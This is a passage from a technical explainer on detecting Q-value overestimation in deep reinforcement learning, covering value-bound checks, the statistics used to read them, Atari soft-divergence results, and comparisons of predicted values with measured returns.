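In *Maxmin Q-learning*, Lan, Pan and colleagues (2020) explain that this can happen because overestimation encourages an agent to explore uncertain actions, while underestimation discourages it. They built a small task in which the agent can either end the episode for a reward of 0 or enter a state with eight actions and very noisy rewards. When those rewards averaged slightly above zero, Q-learning found the best policy fastest, while Double Q-learning underestimated them and settled on a worse one. When they averaged slightly below zero, Double Q-learning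 was the fastest.

Ly and colleagues found that the ratios almost always peaked between epochs 15 and 50, around when returns began to level off, and later fell. They suggest that overestimation may occur only while an agent is still learning. The ratio can't establish this, because an estimate well below the bound can still be too high. In Asterix, for example, a ratio of 0.5 means an estimate of 50, although even the best method averaged fewer than 20 points per episode.

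Because of exploration, the agents' training returns when the ratios peaked are a poor guide to what the greedy policy would have earned. Ly and colleagues reduced the proportion of random actions steadily from 100 percent to 10 percent over the million steps. If the epochs were equally long, the agents still chose between 55 and 87 percent of their actions at random at that stage.

### Maximum, mean or percentile

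The maximum recorded Q-value is the most sensitive statistic, since it exceeds the bound whenever any recorded estimate does, but random errors also affect it most.

Suppose many state-action pairs have a true value of 95, the bound is 100, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. An estimate exceeds the bound only if its error is more than 5, or 2.5 standard deviations, which happens in about 62 of every 10,000 readings. The expected maximum is 101.5 for 1,000 readings, 102.7 for 10,000 and 104.7 for a million.

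The estimate of 102.7 is 7.7 too high, so the check has found a real error. The maximum is misleading only if the researcher takes it as typical, because the average error in this example is zero.

An agent that trains on a batch of 32 at every step, as in Ly and colleagues' experiments, processes 320,000 transitions in 10,000 steps. The network outputs six Q-values for each state, so those steps produce more than a million readings. Many of the readings come from the same or similar states and share their errors, so the maximum usually rises less than it would with independent readings.

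A high percentile is more stable. In the same example, the 99th percentile is 99.7 no matter how many readings the researcher takes, so it stays just under the bound. However, inflation in fewer than 1 percent of the readings does not show up in it, even if those estimates have reached 1,000.

Inflation must be much more widespread to push the mean above the bound. If 31 estimates in a batch are 50 and one is 150, the mean is only 53. A mean above the bound is strong evidence of widespread overestimation, because random errors largely cancel. In the example above, the mean of 32 independent readings has a standard deviation of 0.35, so a true average of 95 would almost never produce a mean above 100.

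Researchers tracked the mean Q-value before they used the normalised maximum. According to *Automated Vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning* (Ye, Zhang and Sun, 2018), Mnih and colleagues tracked average Q-values when they trained DQN, and other researchers adopted the practice. To judge whether such a curve had converged, Ye and colleagues derived a reference value of r/(1−γ), where r is the maximum reward.

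Ye and colleagues applied the check to a simulated car learning to follow the vehicle ahead. In normal driving, the reward was the car's speed divided by 80 km/h, minus its distance from that vehicle divided by 100 metres. At 80 km/h with a two-second gap, the reward is about 0.56 per step, which gives a reference value of 56 at γ = 0.99. The highest average Q-value in training was 42.0, and they took its closeness to 56 as support for their reward function.

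Their reference is the value of driving steadily in the desired way, so it can't serve as a strict bound. The reward formula gives more for following closely. At the same speed and a gap of 20 metres, it gives 0.8 per step, or a value of 80 if the car could sustain it. An accurate estimate could therefore exceed 56. An average of 42 also doesn't rule out much higher estimates for individual states.

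### Which states and actions

Most implementations can read Q-values for replayed states without extra computation, because training already computes them. CleanRL, a library of reinforcement learning implementations, logs the mean Q-value of the states and actions in each batch from the replay buffer. Its documentation recommends using this mean to judge whether the agent is overestimating or underestimating.

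The logged mean Q-value covers only the action the agent took in each state. A DQN target uses the highest estimate among all actions in the next state, including actions the agent has never tried there. No reward from that state has corrected the estimates for these untried actions, so they can be much too high without directly affecting the logged mean. Taking the maximum over all the network's outputs includes these estimates in the check.

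Reading the Q-values of every action also helps estimate the network's noise in MinAtar. The full action set has six actions in every game, even when some of them do nothing. In Freeway, the player can only move up or down, so moving left has the same effect as standing still. The two actions have the same true Q-value in every state, so any difference between their estimates is error. The spread of those differences indicates how noisy the network is, although it misses any error that both actions share.

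Replayed states also come partly from older policies, so states from recent episodes are better for checking how the agent values the situations it currently encounters. Nagarajan and colleagues record estimates during separate evaluation periods, for every state and action in the completed episodes, because they compare each estimate with the return that followed.

With replayed or recently visited states, the maximum Q-value can rise either because the estimates have grown or because the agent has reached more valuable states. Using a fixed set of states rules out the second cause. The blog post *How to inspect your deep Q-learning?* tracks all four Q-values at one position in a small grid, where reaching the target earns 1 and every other step earns 0. In a successful run, the values levelled off near 1, the most the agent could earn. In a less healthy run, the agent still preferred the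 right action, but the values of the other three had drifted away from its value.

A fixed state can also have a much tighter bound than the task as a whole. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (2022) uses CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole and earns 1 per step for at most 200 steps. At γ = 0.999, the optimal value of the starting state is about 181, while the general bound, R_max/(1−γ), is 1,000. The agent performed well, but its estimates for the starting state varied widely and were too high. An estimate of 300 would exceed the optimal value by about 119 but would be only 0.3 times the general bound.

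However, a handful of fixed states can easily miss overestimation. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) reports that in MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, DQN drastically overestimated values around the goal, and Double DQN reduced the error without removing it. Q-values read only at the starting position could miss such a local error. A fixed set should therefore include states from different parts of the task, and a researcher who collects it before training should add states that the agent reaches only later.

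### Which network

Inflated Q-values appear first in the online network, the one that training updates, because the target network is only a periodic copy of it. In Ly and colleagues' experiments, 10,000 steps produced up to 10,000 versions of the online network but only ten new target networks, so a brief peak in the online network's Q-values could disappear before the next copy.

An inflated value in the target network matters more for later training because it enters the targets. A researcher could also record the targets themselves. Suppose a target exceeds the bound B by d. Its reward is at most (1−γ)B, so the estimate Q it uses for the next state must satisfy

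(1−γ)B + γQ ≥ B + d, and therefore Q ≥ B + d/γ

A target above the bound always comes from an estimate further above it, but if the reward is small, an estimate above the bound can produce a target below it. For example, an estimate of 100.5 and a reward of 0 give a target of 99.5 at γ = 0.99. Checking targets therefore catches fewer violations than checking the estimates.

With an ensemble, the check can read one network's Q-value, the average or the minimum. In the earlier example with a true value of 95, a single network exceeds 100 about once in 160 readings. The average of two networks with independent errors does so about once in 4,900 readings, and their minimum about once in 26,000, because both networks must exceed 100 at once. Reading the minimum removes most noise but hides inflation that affects only one network.

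Using the minimum in training targets has a separate effect, which Lan and colleagues calculated. They extended Thrun and Schwartz's model of equally good actions with uniform errors between −τ and τ to an ensemble of N networks. With M actions, the average error in the target is

γτ(1−2t), where t = M! / [(1+1/N)(2+1/N)…(M+1/N)]

For the six actions in MinAtar, the target's average bias is 0.71γτ with one network, 0.32γτ with two, 0.05γτ with three and −0.13γτ with four, where a negative value means the target is too low. Ly and colleagues used two networks in their experiments, which would still leave some upward bias under these assumptions.

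A low ratio for Maxmin DQN could therefore reflect less overestimation in training, a more conservative choice of which Q-values to read, or both. Ly and colleagues don't specify which network's values they plotted or which states they used. If they plotted the ensemble minimum for Maxmin DQN and a single network for DQN, some of the difference between the curves comes from the measurement. Plotting one network from each ensemble would make the comparison with DQN fairer, and plotting the minimum as well would show the values used in Maxmin DQN's targets. Nagarajan and colleagues measure overestimation in their own two-estimate algorithm using the average of the two estimates, which the agent also uses to choose actions during training.

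### Is a violation noise or inflation?

A researcher who knows how noisy the estimates are can judge whether a violation is too large to be noise. If the true value is 95 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 2, a maximum of 103 among 10,000 readings is unremarkable. A maximum of 115 would be ten standard deviations above the true value, which random error alone can't plausibly explain. The researcher can get a rough standard deviation from the spread of repeated estimates for the same state and action over a short period late in training.

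How long the maximum stays above the bound is harder to interpret. In the example, about 62 of every 10,000 readings exceed the bound, so the maximum will exceed it in virtually every interval of training. A ratio that hovers around 1.03 for the whole run may just be noise. Inflation is more likely if the ratio keeps rising and the 99th percentile and mean rise with it.

It also helps to record which state-action pairs exceed the bound. If the cause is noise that changes with each update, the violations will move from pair to pair, and the average of several successive estimates for any one pair will fall back towards 95. If the same pairs stay above the bound after many updates, the network has a persistent error for those pairs.

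The observation period has to be long enough for errors to build up through bootstrapping. At γ = 0.99, reaching half the possible excess takes at least 69 rounds of bootstrapping. In Ly and colleagues' set-up, that is 69,000 steps if each refresh of the target network counts as a round. If their epochs were equally long, the peaks they observed came after roughly 150,000 to 500,000 steps, which left ample time for this build-up.

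If the ratio of the estimate to the bound climbs towards 1 and stops just below it, the estimate may still be inflated. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a network trains repeatedly on one transition, and each update also raises the estimate used in that transition's target. The inflation has a finite limit, which depends on the reward and the discount factor. In the simplest case, the network can't distinguish the state before the transition from the state after it, so both have the same estimate Q. The target is then r + γQ, and Q settles at r/(1−γ). If r is the maximum reward, this limit equals the value bound, even if the agent can collect that reward only once. With r = 1 and γ = 0.99, the true value could be 1 and the estimate close to 100, and the ratio would never exceed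 1.

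## What did the check find across Atari agents?

The first large study to use the value bound was an Atari experiment that van Hasselt and colleagues published in 2018. Deep Q-learning combines all three parts of the deadly triad (bootstrapping, off-policy learning and function approximation), and they wanted to know how often it diverges in practice. They trained hundreds of DQN variants and recorded which ones produced Q-values beyond the bound. They called this soft divergence, to distinguish it from growth without limit.

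The study is now dated. It used small networks and short runs, and the variant whose Q-values exceeded the bound most often had no target network, although DQN had included one since 2015. Later work has confirmed some of its findings and qualified others.

### The agents

Van Hasselt and colleagues tried 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, with three random seeds each, for a total of 57,456 runs. Each run lasted about 20 million frames. The agent repeated each action for four frames, so it made about 5 million decisions per run. The runs were too short to reach the best scores of the time but long enough to show how the Q-values behaved.

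With clipped rewards and γ = 0.99, true Q-values had to lie between −100 and 100. The study tracked the largest absolute Q-value, so its soft-divergence rates also count any runs whose estimates fell below −100. The share of runs with a proven overestimate may therefore be somewhat lower than the published rates.

The first setting was how the agent computes the bootstrap target. The agent selects an action in the next state and estimates that action's value, and each step can use either the online network or the target network.

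| Name in the study | Network that chooses the action | Network that values it |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Online | Online |
| Target Q-learning | Target | Target |
| Inverse double Q-learning | Target | Online |
| Double Q-learning | Online | Target |

Ordinary DQN uses target Q-learning, and Double DQN uses double Q-learning. Inverse double Q-learning is an artificial variant that reduces maximisation bias, as double Q-learning does, but lacks the stability of values from a delayed copy, so it helps to separate the two effects.

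The other settings varied the three parts of the triad. The agents summed one, three or ten real rewards before bootstrapping. Their networks had two convolutional layers and one fully connected hidden layer, in four sizes. The smallest had 4 and 8 channels in its convolutional layers and 64 hidden units, and the largest had 32 and 64 channels and 512 hidden units.

Van Hasselt and colleagues varied how off-policy the training was by using prioritised replay, which draws a transition with probability proportional to |error|^α. The error is the gap between the estimate and its target when the agent last used or stored the transition. They set α to 0 (uniform replay), 1/2, 1 or 2. At α = 2, a transition with ten times the error of another comes up 100 times as often.

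They ran each nonzero α with and without an importance-sampling correction, which shrinks the updates from frequently drawn transitions. With their exponent of 0.4, the correction was only partial. A transition drawn 100 times as often as another had its updates shrunk by a factor of 6.3, so it still had about 16 times the influence. Uniform replay and the six prioritised versions make seven replay settings, for a total of 4 × 3 × 4 × 7 = 336 combinations.

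### How often did estimates pass the bound?

Soft divergence occurred in 61 percent of Q-learning runs and 33 percent of inverse double Q-learning runs. The two methods that took their values from the target network were the most stable. About 10 percent of double Q-learning runs showed soft divergence at every network size.

Q-learning and inverse double Q-learning both value actions with the online network, so the drop from 61 to 33 percent between them suggests that maximisation bias contributed to the violations. The further drop to about 10 percent for double Q-learning suggests that taking values from the online network also contributed.

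| Change in setting | Q-learning | Double Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| From one reward before bootstrapping to ten | 94% to 21% | Also fell |
| From small networks to larger ones | 53% to 67% | About 10% throughout |
| From uniform to prioritised replay | 52% to 77% | 2% to 23% |

Each percentage combines runs across all the other settings, so the 94 percent for one-step Q-learning includes runs with heavy prioritisation. The experiment had equal numbers of one-step, three-step and ten-step runs, so the overall rate of 61 percent implies about 68 percent for three-step Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues describe pooling over settings and seeds but don't describe pooling over games, so 61 percent may not be the share of individual game runs that passed 100.

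The large effect of multi-step targets is consistent with how fitting errors accumulate. If each fit can overshoot its target by a fraction κ of the largest estimate, the excess stays bounded only when κ is below 1−γⁿ, where n is the number of real rewards in the target. At γ = 0.99, this threshold is 1 percent for one reward, 3 percent for three and 9.6 percent for ten. The estimates of a network that overshoots by 5 percent could therefore diverge with one-step or three-step targets but not with ten-step targets.

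The effect of prioritised replay doesn't depend on maximisation bias. In *Investigating the Interplay of Prioritized Replay and Generalization*, Panahi, Patterson and colleagues (2024) trained a network to estimate the values of a fixed random policy on a chain of 50 states, with a reward of 1 at the far end. The targets contained no maximum, and the data came from that same policy. When replay drew transitions in proportion to their error, without any correction, the error in the network's values rose sharply early in training and then fell.

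Panahi and colleagues suggest that the agent replayed the rewarded transition too often, which raised the estimates of nearby states. The resulting errors then led to more replay, and the overestimation spread along the chain. The rise was smaller when they refreshed the target network less often. It didn't occur with the original version of prioritised replay, which mixes in uniform samples and corrects the updates. This agrees with the Atari results, where soft-divergence rates were up to 10 percent higher without the correction.

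Larger networks diverged more, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected them to diverge less because a network with enough capacity might behave more like a table. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, found larger networks more stable on small tasks whose optimal values they could compute. But they calculated the targets exactly for every state and action and kept them fixed during each fit. In plain Q-learning on Atari, the targets change with every batch of 32 transitions, and a large network may be less stable under those conditions.

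Fu and colleagues observed divergence in only 0.9 percent of their experiments with function approximation. They counted an experiment as divergent only when its largest Q-value exceeded ten times a reference value, so an estimate five times the reference would not have counted. Their rate therefore measures something different from the 61 percent for Q-learning on Atari.

The 61 percent figure also does not apply to every agent without a target network. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) introduced PQN, a Q-learning agent that trains stably on Atari without a target network or a large replay buffer. PQN relies on layer normalisation, which rescales the activity within each layer, and on a penalty for large weights.

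### Recovery after a violation

In many of the 2018 runs, the largest Q-value rose quickly to more than a million, over 10,000 times the bound. It then typically fell back below 100. A similar rise and fall occurs in Tsitsiklis and Van Roy's two-state example when the approximator has a second adjustable parameter.

No run produced a floating-point error, which was van Hasselt and colleagues' test for unbounded divergence. This test is lenient because single-precision numbers overflow only at about 3 × 10³⁸. Their optimiser, Adam, may also have slowed the growth. It rescales the gradients so that each update moves a weight by at most roughly the step size, which was 0.0001. A run made about 1.2 million updates, so a weight could move by about 120 in total.

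Several layers of such weights can still produce enormous values, because each layer multiplies the output of the one before. But under this limit, the values grow as a power of the number of updates rather than exponentially. According to *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the analysis in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023) predicts this kind of growth for multilayer networks trained with Adam on a fixed dataset.

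*A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014) reports that Q-learning with a linear approximator had a high probability of diverging on the same games. Deep networks therefore seem to have made permanent divergence less likely, although the two studies differ in many other ways.

Once a network fits its targets well again, discounting brings the values down. Suppose every estimate is a million too high and every later fit is exact. With one-step targets, each refresh of the target network reduces the excess by 1 percent, so shrinking it to 1 takes about 1,375 refreshes. Van Hasselt and colleagues refreshed the target network every 10,000 frames, so this would take almost 14 million frames, which is most of a run. With ten-step targets, it would take about 1.4 million frames.

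Actual recovery can be faster. The target for an episode's last action contains no estimate, so accurate values can spread backwards from the end. Q-learning without a target network also avoids the delay between target refreshes.

Estimates that fall back below 100 may still be inaccurate. A violation can also keep affecting the agent after it ends, because the agent has been choosing actions based on inflated values and storing the results in its replay buffer. The buffer held a million transitions, equivalent to 4 million frames, so the agent could keep training on this experience for a fifth of the run.

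*Qgraph-bounded Q-learning* (2020) reports that soft divergence, but not unbounded divergence, occurred even when networks were trained repeatedly on a fixed set of transitions. The estimates varied most between random seeds for transitions that were disconnected in the graph of stored experience, even though their correct values could be computed.

Recovery is less certain in robot-control agents that make many gradient updates per environment step, a practice that *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (2024) links to value divergence. Bu and colleagues found that fast early growth in Q-values distinguished the runs that later exploded. Their software stopped a run when its training loss passed 100 million or its mean absolute Q-value passed a million. Some of the Atari runs recovered from Q-values that high, so the stopped runs might have recovered too.

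### Did agents with inflated values play worse?

Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the largest Q-values with human-normalised scores, on which random play scores 0 percent and a human reference player 100 percent. For each combination of settings and seed, they plotted the median score across the 57 games against the median largest Q-value. Combinations with values below the bound more often had high scores, and those above it usually did worse. Training curves for Alien and Ms. Pac-Man also showed high values alongside low returns early in training.

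However, some Q-learning agents with value estimates around 1,000 played reasonably well. Those estimates were at least 900 too high, but van Hasselt and colleagues inferred that they still ranked the actions roughly correctly. For example, if two actions are worth 20 and 18 but the agent estimates 1,000 and 998, it still chooses the better one.

Another possible explanation for the good scores is that the agents' estimates were much more accurate in the states they visited most. The study recorded only the largest value in each interval, and that value may have come from an unusual state.

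Nagarajan, Daley and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions*, built a network that handles the part of the Q-values shared by all actions separately. The network produces one number per action, then a final layer adds a multiple of their average to each. With a multiple of 2, outputs of 3 and 1 become Q-values of 7 and 5. This triples the average from 2 to 6 but leaves the gap between the actions at 2. Across the 57 Atari games, DQN with this layer overestimated much less, had wider gaps between actions and scored higher overall than DQN without it. Overestimation and the gaps changed together, so the experiment can't show which change improved play.

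Inflation can also favour one action and so change how the actions rank. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* describes a feedback loop in which a reward for an action raises the estimate of the same action in similar states, so later targets are more likely to select it. In Alien, the researchers counted how often the best-rated action in the next state matched the action the agent had just taken. With 18 actions, unrelated choices would match about 1.8 times in a batch of 32, and the observed counts were consistently higher. Some of these matches may have been correct, since moving in the same direction for several steps is often sensible.

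The correlation between violations and scores doesn't show that inflated values caused the poor play. Ten-step targets reduced violations and improved scores, but they also carry rewards back to earlier states faster, which could raise scores in a short run even if inflated values did no harm. Larger networks had more violations under Q-learning yet achieved the best scores.

The advantage of larger networks has limits. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that DQN's scores fell as its networks became deeper and wider, while the gradients shrank almost to zero. The 2018 networks were all small and had the same depth, so both results can be right.

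The best combination in the 2018 study used plain Q-learning with ten-step returns, a large network and uniform replay. It scored about 75 percent in the median game, although plain Q-learning violated the bound more often than any other target, with a soft-divergence rate of 61 percent. A researcher who had rejected Q-learning because of that rate would have excluded the best combination.

The plot also leaves out results for individual games because it shows only medians. A combination of training choices can have a median below 100 even if its largest Q-value exceeds 100 in 28 of the 57 games. The plot therefore can't show how well a violation in one game predicts the score in that game. It does support treating a violation as a reason to inspect the training choices, especially when the agent also scores poorly.

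Experiments that reduced divergence directly had mixed effects on performance. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* describes agents that learned simulated robot control from small fixed datasets. The researchers added a slowly changing target network, then a second Q-network, then layer normalisation. Each addition helped suppress divergence and raised the total score over nine tasks. But in one of Bu and colleagues' tasks, layer normalisation prevented the explosions and lowered the return. Among the pairs of runs in which neither had an explosion, the agents with layer normalisation ended with about a third of the return of those without it.

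*Deep Double Q-learning*, by Nagarajan and colleagues, is the closest later test on Atari. It used the same reward clipping and discount factor as the 2018 study but trained agents for ten times as many frames. Its algorithm trains two Q-functions, as the original Double Q-learning does. When the two shared hidden layers, the algorithm overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games, and its average score over the middle half of the results was 31 percent higher.

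Putting the two Q-functions in separate networks reduced the estimates further, often below the true values, but the improvement in score was only 23 percent. In a smaller set of 11 games, giving each network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again and made the scores substantially worse.

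## How much overestimation can stay below the bound?

Suppose an agent can earn a reward of 1 at most once every 20 steps, with γ = 0.99. Its true Q-values are highest when the next reward is one step away, and even then they cannot exceed

1 + γ²⁰ + γ⁴⁰ + … = 1/(1−0.99²⁰) ≈ 5.5

The value bound is still 100 because it depends on the size of the largest reward, not on how often the agent can collect it. The check would not flag an estimate of 99, even though that is 18 times the largest possible true value.

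Modest fitting errors can produce overestimates of this kind. If every fit overshoots its target by 0.5, the excess can build up to 0.5/(1−γ), or 50. The estimates would then level off at about 55, ten times the true value, and the normalised maximum Q would level off at 0.55.

### Rarer rewards and higher discount factors

For a reward of 1 every m steps, the bound divided by the largest true value is

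(1−γᵐ)/(1−γ) = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵐ⁻¹

An estimate can be this many times the true value without exceeding the bound. Longer gaps between rewards add terms to the sum, and a higher γ makes the terms larger. The sum has m terms, none above 1, so it is at most m. It is also always less than 1/(1−γ).

| Steps between rewards | γ = 0.9 (bound 10) | γ = 0.99 (bound 100) | γ = 0.999 (bound 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
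| 20 | 1.14 (8.8 times) | 5.5 (18 times) | 50 (20 times) |
| 100 | 1.00 (10 times) | 1.58 (63 times) | 10.5 (95 times) |
| 500 | 1.00 (10 times) | 1.01 (99 times) | 2.54 (394 times) |

Each cell gives the largest true value, followed by the factor by which an estimate can overstate it without exceeding the bound. With a reward every 20 steps, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.999 only roughly doubles this factor, but the gap between the true value and the bound grows from about 9 to about 950.

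These are the values just before a reward. There is even more room for error just after one. With rewards 500 steps apart and γ = 0.99, the true value at that point is about 0.007, so an estimate could be 15,000 times the true value without exceeding the bound.

Random rewards have a similar effect when the largest one is far above the average. *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* includes a 3-by-3 grid in which each ordinary step gives a reward of either −12 or 10, for an average of −1, and reaching the goal gives 5. At γ = 0.95, the optimal value of the starting state is 0.36. Tabular Q-learning estimated it at 14.75, about 41 times the optimal value. The largest reward is 10, so the bound is 200, and the estimate was only 7 percent of it.

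In CartPole at γ = 0.999, the optimal value of about 181 is so far below the general bound of 1,000 that an error of more than 800 could go unnoticed. The check would still have caught the DQN agent's error of 1,459. At γ = 0.97, it would also have caught the agent's error of only 3.5, because the optimal value and the bound are both about 33. The agent performed equally well with either discount factor.

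In *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping* (2022), a simulated robot's predicted Q-values were between 50 and 55 after 40,000 training iterations at γ = 0.99, very far from the true values. If no reward in that task exceeded 1, the bound was 1/(1 − γ) = 100, and the predictions were about half of it.

### Comparing predictions with actual returns

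A more direct way to measure overestimation is to run the agent, add up the discounted rewards that follow each action and subtract them from the Q-value that the network predicted. Nagarajan and colleagues did this for Double DQN and for their own algorithm, Deep Double Q-learning, in 57 Atari games:

1. After every 250,000 training steps, they paused learning and let the agent play for 125,000 steps. It took the action with the highest Q-value, except that it chose at random with probability 0.001 on each step.
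2. They clipped the rewards to between −1 and 1, as in training, and discounted them with the training value of γ, 0.99.
3. For every state and action in the completed episodes, they recorded the predicted Q-value and the return that followed. They discarded unfinished episodes.
4. They subtracted the average return from the average prediction.

For example, if an episode has three steps with rewards of 0, 0 and 1, the returns from the last step to the first are 1, 0.99 and 0.98, which average 0.99. If the network predicts 3, 2.5 and 2 for the three actions, its average prediction is 2.5 and the overestimation is 2.5 − 0.99 = 1.51.

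The returns have to be in the same units as the rewards the agent was trained on. Suppose a game awards 200 points for an event that clipping turns into a reward of 1. If the agent predicts 50 and the clipped return is 5, it overestimates by 45. In game points, the same return would be 1,000, and the prediction would appear to be 950 too low.

Because the agent occasionally takes a random action, its returns don't exactly match the greedy policy's value and can even exceed it. In Breakout, for example, the player has to press the fire button to launch the ball after losing a life. A greedy agent that always picks another action would wait forever, but a random press launches the ball. The measured return is then higher than the greedy policy's true value, so the overestimation is larger than it appears.

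### Episodes cut off by a time limit

Nagarajan and colleagues stopped evaluation episodes after 27,000 steps, or 30 minutes of play. The rewards after the cutoff are unknown, so they substituted the agent's own Q-value for the last state. This puts some of the error back into the measurement, because the same overestimation appears in both the prediction and the return.

Suppose every estimate is 50 too high. For an action k steps before the cut, the return is then too high by 50γᵏ, and the measured error is only

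50(1 − γᵏ)

That is 0.5 for the last action, 32 for an action 100 steps before the cut, and almost 50 for one 500 steps before it.

The Q-value borrowed at the time limit hardly mattered in the Atari experiments. In an episode cut at 27,000 steps, it has a weight below 0.005 for over 98 percent of the actions. In 37 of the 57 games, no evaluation episode reached the time limit. In a task with a 200-step limit, however, about 43 percent of a uniform error would disappear from the average at γ = 0.99. If the episodes are long enough, a researcher can reduce the problem by leaving out the actions closest to the cut.

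### Overestimation in 56 of 57 games

By this measure, Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, where the agents earned no rewards. In the 2018 experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, only 2 percent of double Q-learning runs with uniform replay passed the value bound. Those runs were shorter and used smaller networks, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. Still, the bound was 100 in both studies, and the contrast suggests that most of Double DQN's overestimation stays below it.

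Deep Double Q-learning, which trains two Q-functions, overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 games. It scored better over the course of training in 47 games, so in at least five games it scored better without overestimating less.

Each of its Q-functions received half as many updates per environment step as Double DQN's single Q-function. To test whether this explained the lower estimates, Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the number of updates in 11 of the games. The agents still overestimated less than Double DQN, but their scores fell.

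Nagarajan and colleagues also tried a version whose two Q-functions shared only the convolutional layers, which process the image. This was a middle ground between the standard version, with shared hidden layers, and the one with separate networks. It overestimated less than the standard version, but improved the average score over Double DQN by about the same amount (32 percent, compared with 31 percent for the standard version).

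### Earlier measurements

Van Hasselt and colleagues had already compared Q-values with returns in the 2016 paper that introduced Double DQN. They averaged the highest Q-value in each state over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps. After training, they ran the best policy and averaged the discounted return from every state it visited. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games they tested.

They plotted the returns of that single policy as a horizontal line and the estimates as a curve over training. Only the end of the curve is comparable with the line, because the earlier estimates were for different policies. Nagarajan and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring returns in every evaluation phase.

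In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's estimates rose so far that the plots needed a logarithmic scale, and its scores dropped when the estimates began to rise. Double DQN was much more stable in both games. In Pong, DQN played optimally even though its estimates were slightly too high.

In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger applied the same idea to simulated robots with continuous actions. Their agents have a critic network that estimates Q-values and an actor network that learns to choose actions with high estimates. They compared the critic's average estimate over 10,000 states with the average discounted return of 1,000 episodes started from states in the replay buffer.

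The established method, DDPG, clearly overestimated values on two walking robots, Hopper and Walker2d. Adapting Double DQN's targets to DDPG barely helped, because the actor changed so slowly that the current and target networks were nearly the same. Training two actors and two critics worked better but left some overestimation. Taking the smaller of two critics' estimates, which is the method used in TD3, reduced it greatly. A particular concern in the TD3 paper was a feedback loop in which the critic overestimates a poor action, the actor learns to choose it, and later targets include the inflated value.

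In *Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) introduced REDQ, an algorithm that trains ten Q-functions and uses the smaller estimate from a random pair in each target. To measure its errors, they ran the current policy from random starting states and subtracted the return from the average of the ten estimates for every state and action visited. They calculated the mean of these differences to find the average error, and the standard deviation to find how unevenly the errors were distributed.

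They also divided each difference by the absolute value of the average return, because returns grow as the agent improves. An error of 10 is 200 percent of an average return of 5 but only 10 percent of an average return of 100. For an estimate of 55 and a true value of 5.5, the normalised bias is 9, so the error is nine times the true value. Dividing the estimate by the bound instead gives 0.55, which looks harmless. But the average return can be close to zero when gains and losses cancel, and normalising by it then makes a tiny error look enormous.

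Chen, Wang and colleagues compared REDQ with soft actor-critic (SAC), which has two critics, and with an ensemble that averaged its estimates without taking a minimum. All three algorithms made 20 gradient updates per environment step (an update-to-data ratio of 20). The averaging ensemble's mean bias was slightly closer to zero than REDQ's on the four-legged Ant robot, and SAC's was slightly closer on Humanoid. Both had more uneven errors than REDQ and performed worse. The algorithms also compute their targets differently, so the uneven errors may not be the only reason for the worse performance.

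In tasks with random outcomes, the standard deviation can be above zero even when the network's predictions are correct. If an action pays 0 or 1 with equal probability and then ends the episode, its true value is 0.5. A network that correctly predicts 0.5 will still differ from the outcome by 0.5 on every attempt, so the standard deviation will be 0.5.

### What returns cost to collect, and what they miss

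Checking Q-values against the bound takes almost no computation, but collecting returns takes many extra environment steps. Nagarajan and colleagues' evaluation phases added 25 million steps to the 50 million steps of each training run. Fujimoto and colleagues used 1,000 episodes for each measurement. Hopper and Walker2d episodes last up to 1,000 steps, so a single measurement could take up to a million steps, as many as the whole training run they plotted. This is feasible in a simulator, but a million extra steps would be impractical on a physical robot.

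Fewer episodes give noisier results. Özalp (2026), in *Stochastic Actor-Critic*, ran one test episode after every 1,000 training steps and smoothed the resulting curves. A long episode contains many state-action pairs, but their returns are far from independent because successive returns share nearly all their rewards. At γ = 0.99, two returns must start several hundred steps apart to have little overlap, so an evaluation phase of 125,000 steps contains about 250 separate stretches of 500 steps. If returns have a standard deviation of 3, the standard error of their average is about 3/√250, or 0.19, which is small enough to detect an overestimate of 5 but not one of 0.1.

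A near-greedy policy also visits only some states and rarely takes any action except the one with the highest estimate. Its returns provide no information about an inflated estimate for an action the agent doesn't try, such as one in an old replayed state. Training targets can still use that estimate, and a check against the bound can include it. Fujimoto and colleagues start episodes from replayed states, which covers more situations but requires a simulator that can be restored to those states.

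The returns also reflect the current policy's value, not the optimal one, so the measured overestimation can change even when the predictions don't. If the network predicts 80 and the policy's return falls from 20 to 10, the overestimation rises from 60 to 70. Overestimation and poor scores therefore tend to appear together even when overestimation isn't causing them. This can't be the whole explanation in Asterix and Wizard of Wor, because the Q-values themselves rose steeply.

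The robot in the pushing and grasping experiments may be another example. At γ = 0.5, its predictions were too high in every test scene except the only one it completed. A network that predicts success everywhere would produce this pattern, because its predictions would be accurate where the robot succeeds and too high where it fails.

### Uniform and uneven errors

Overestimating every action by the same amount leaves their ranking unchanged, which may be why some Q-learning agents in the 2018 Atari experiments played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. Much smaller errors can do more harm if they differ between actions. For example, if two actions are worth 5 and 4 and the network estimates 5.5 and 6, the agent chooses the worse one.

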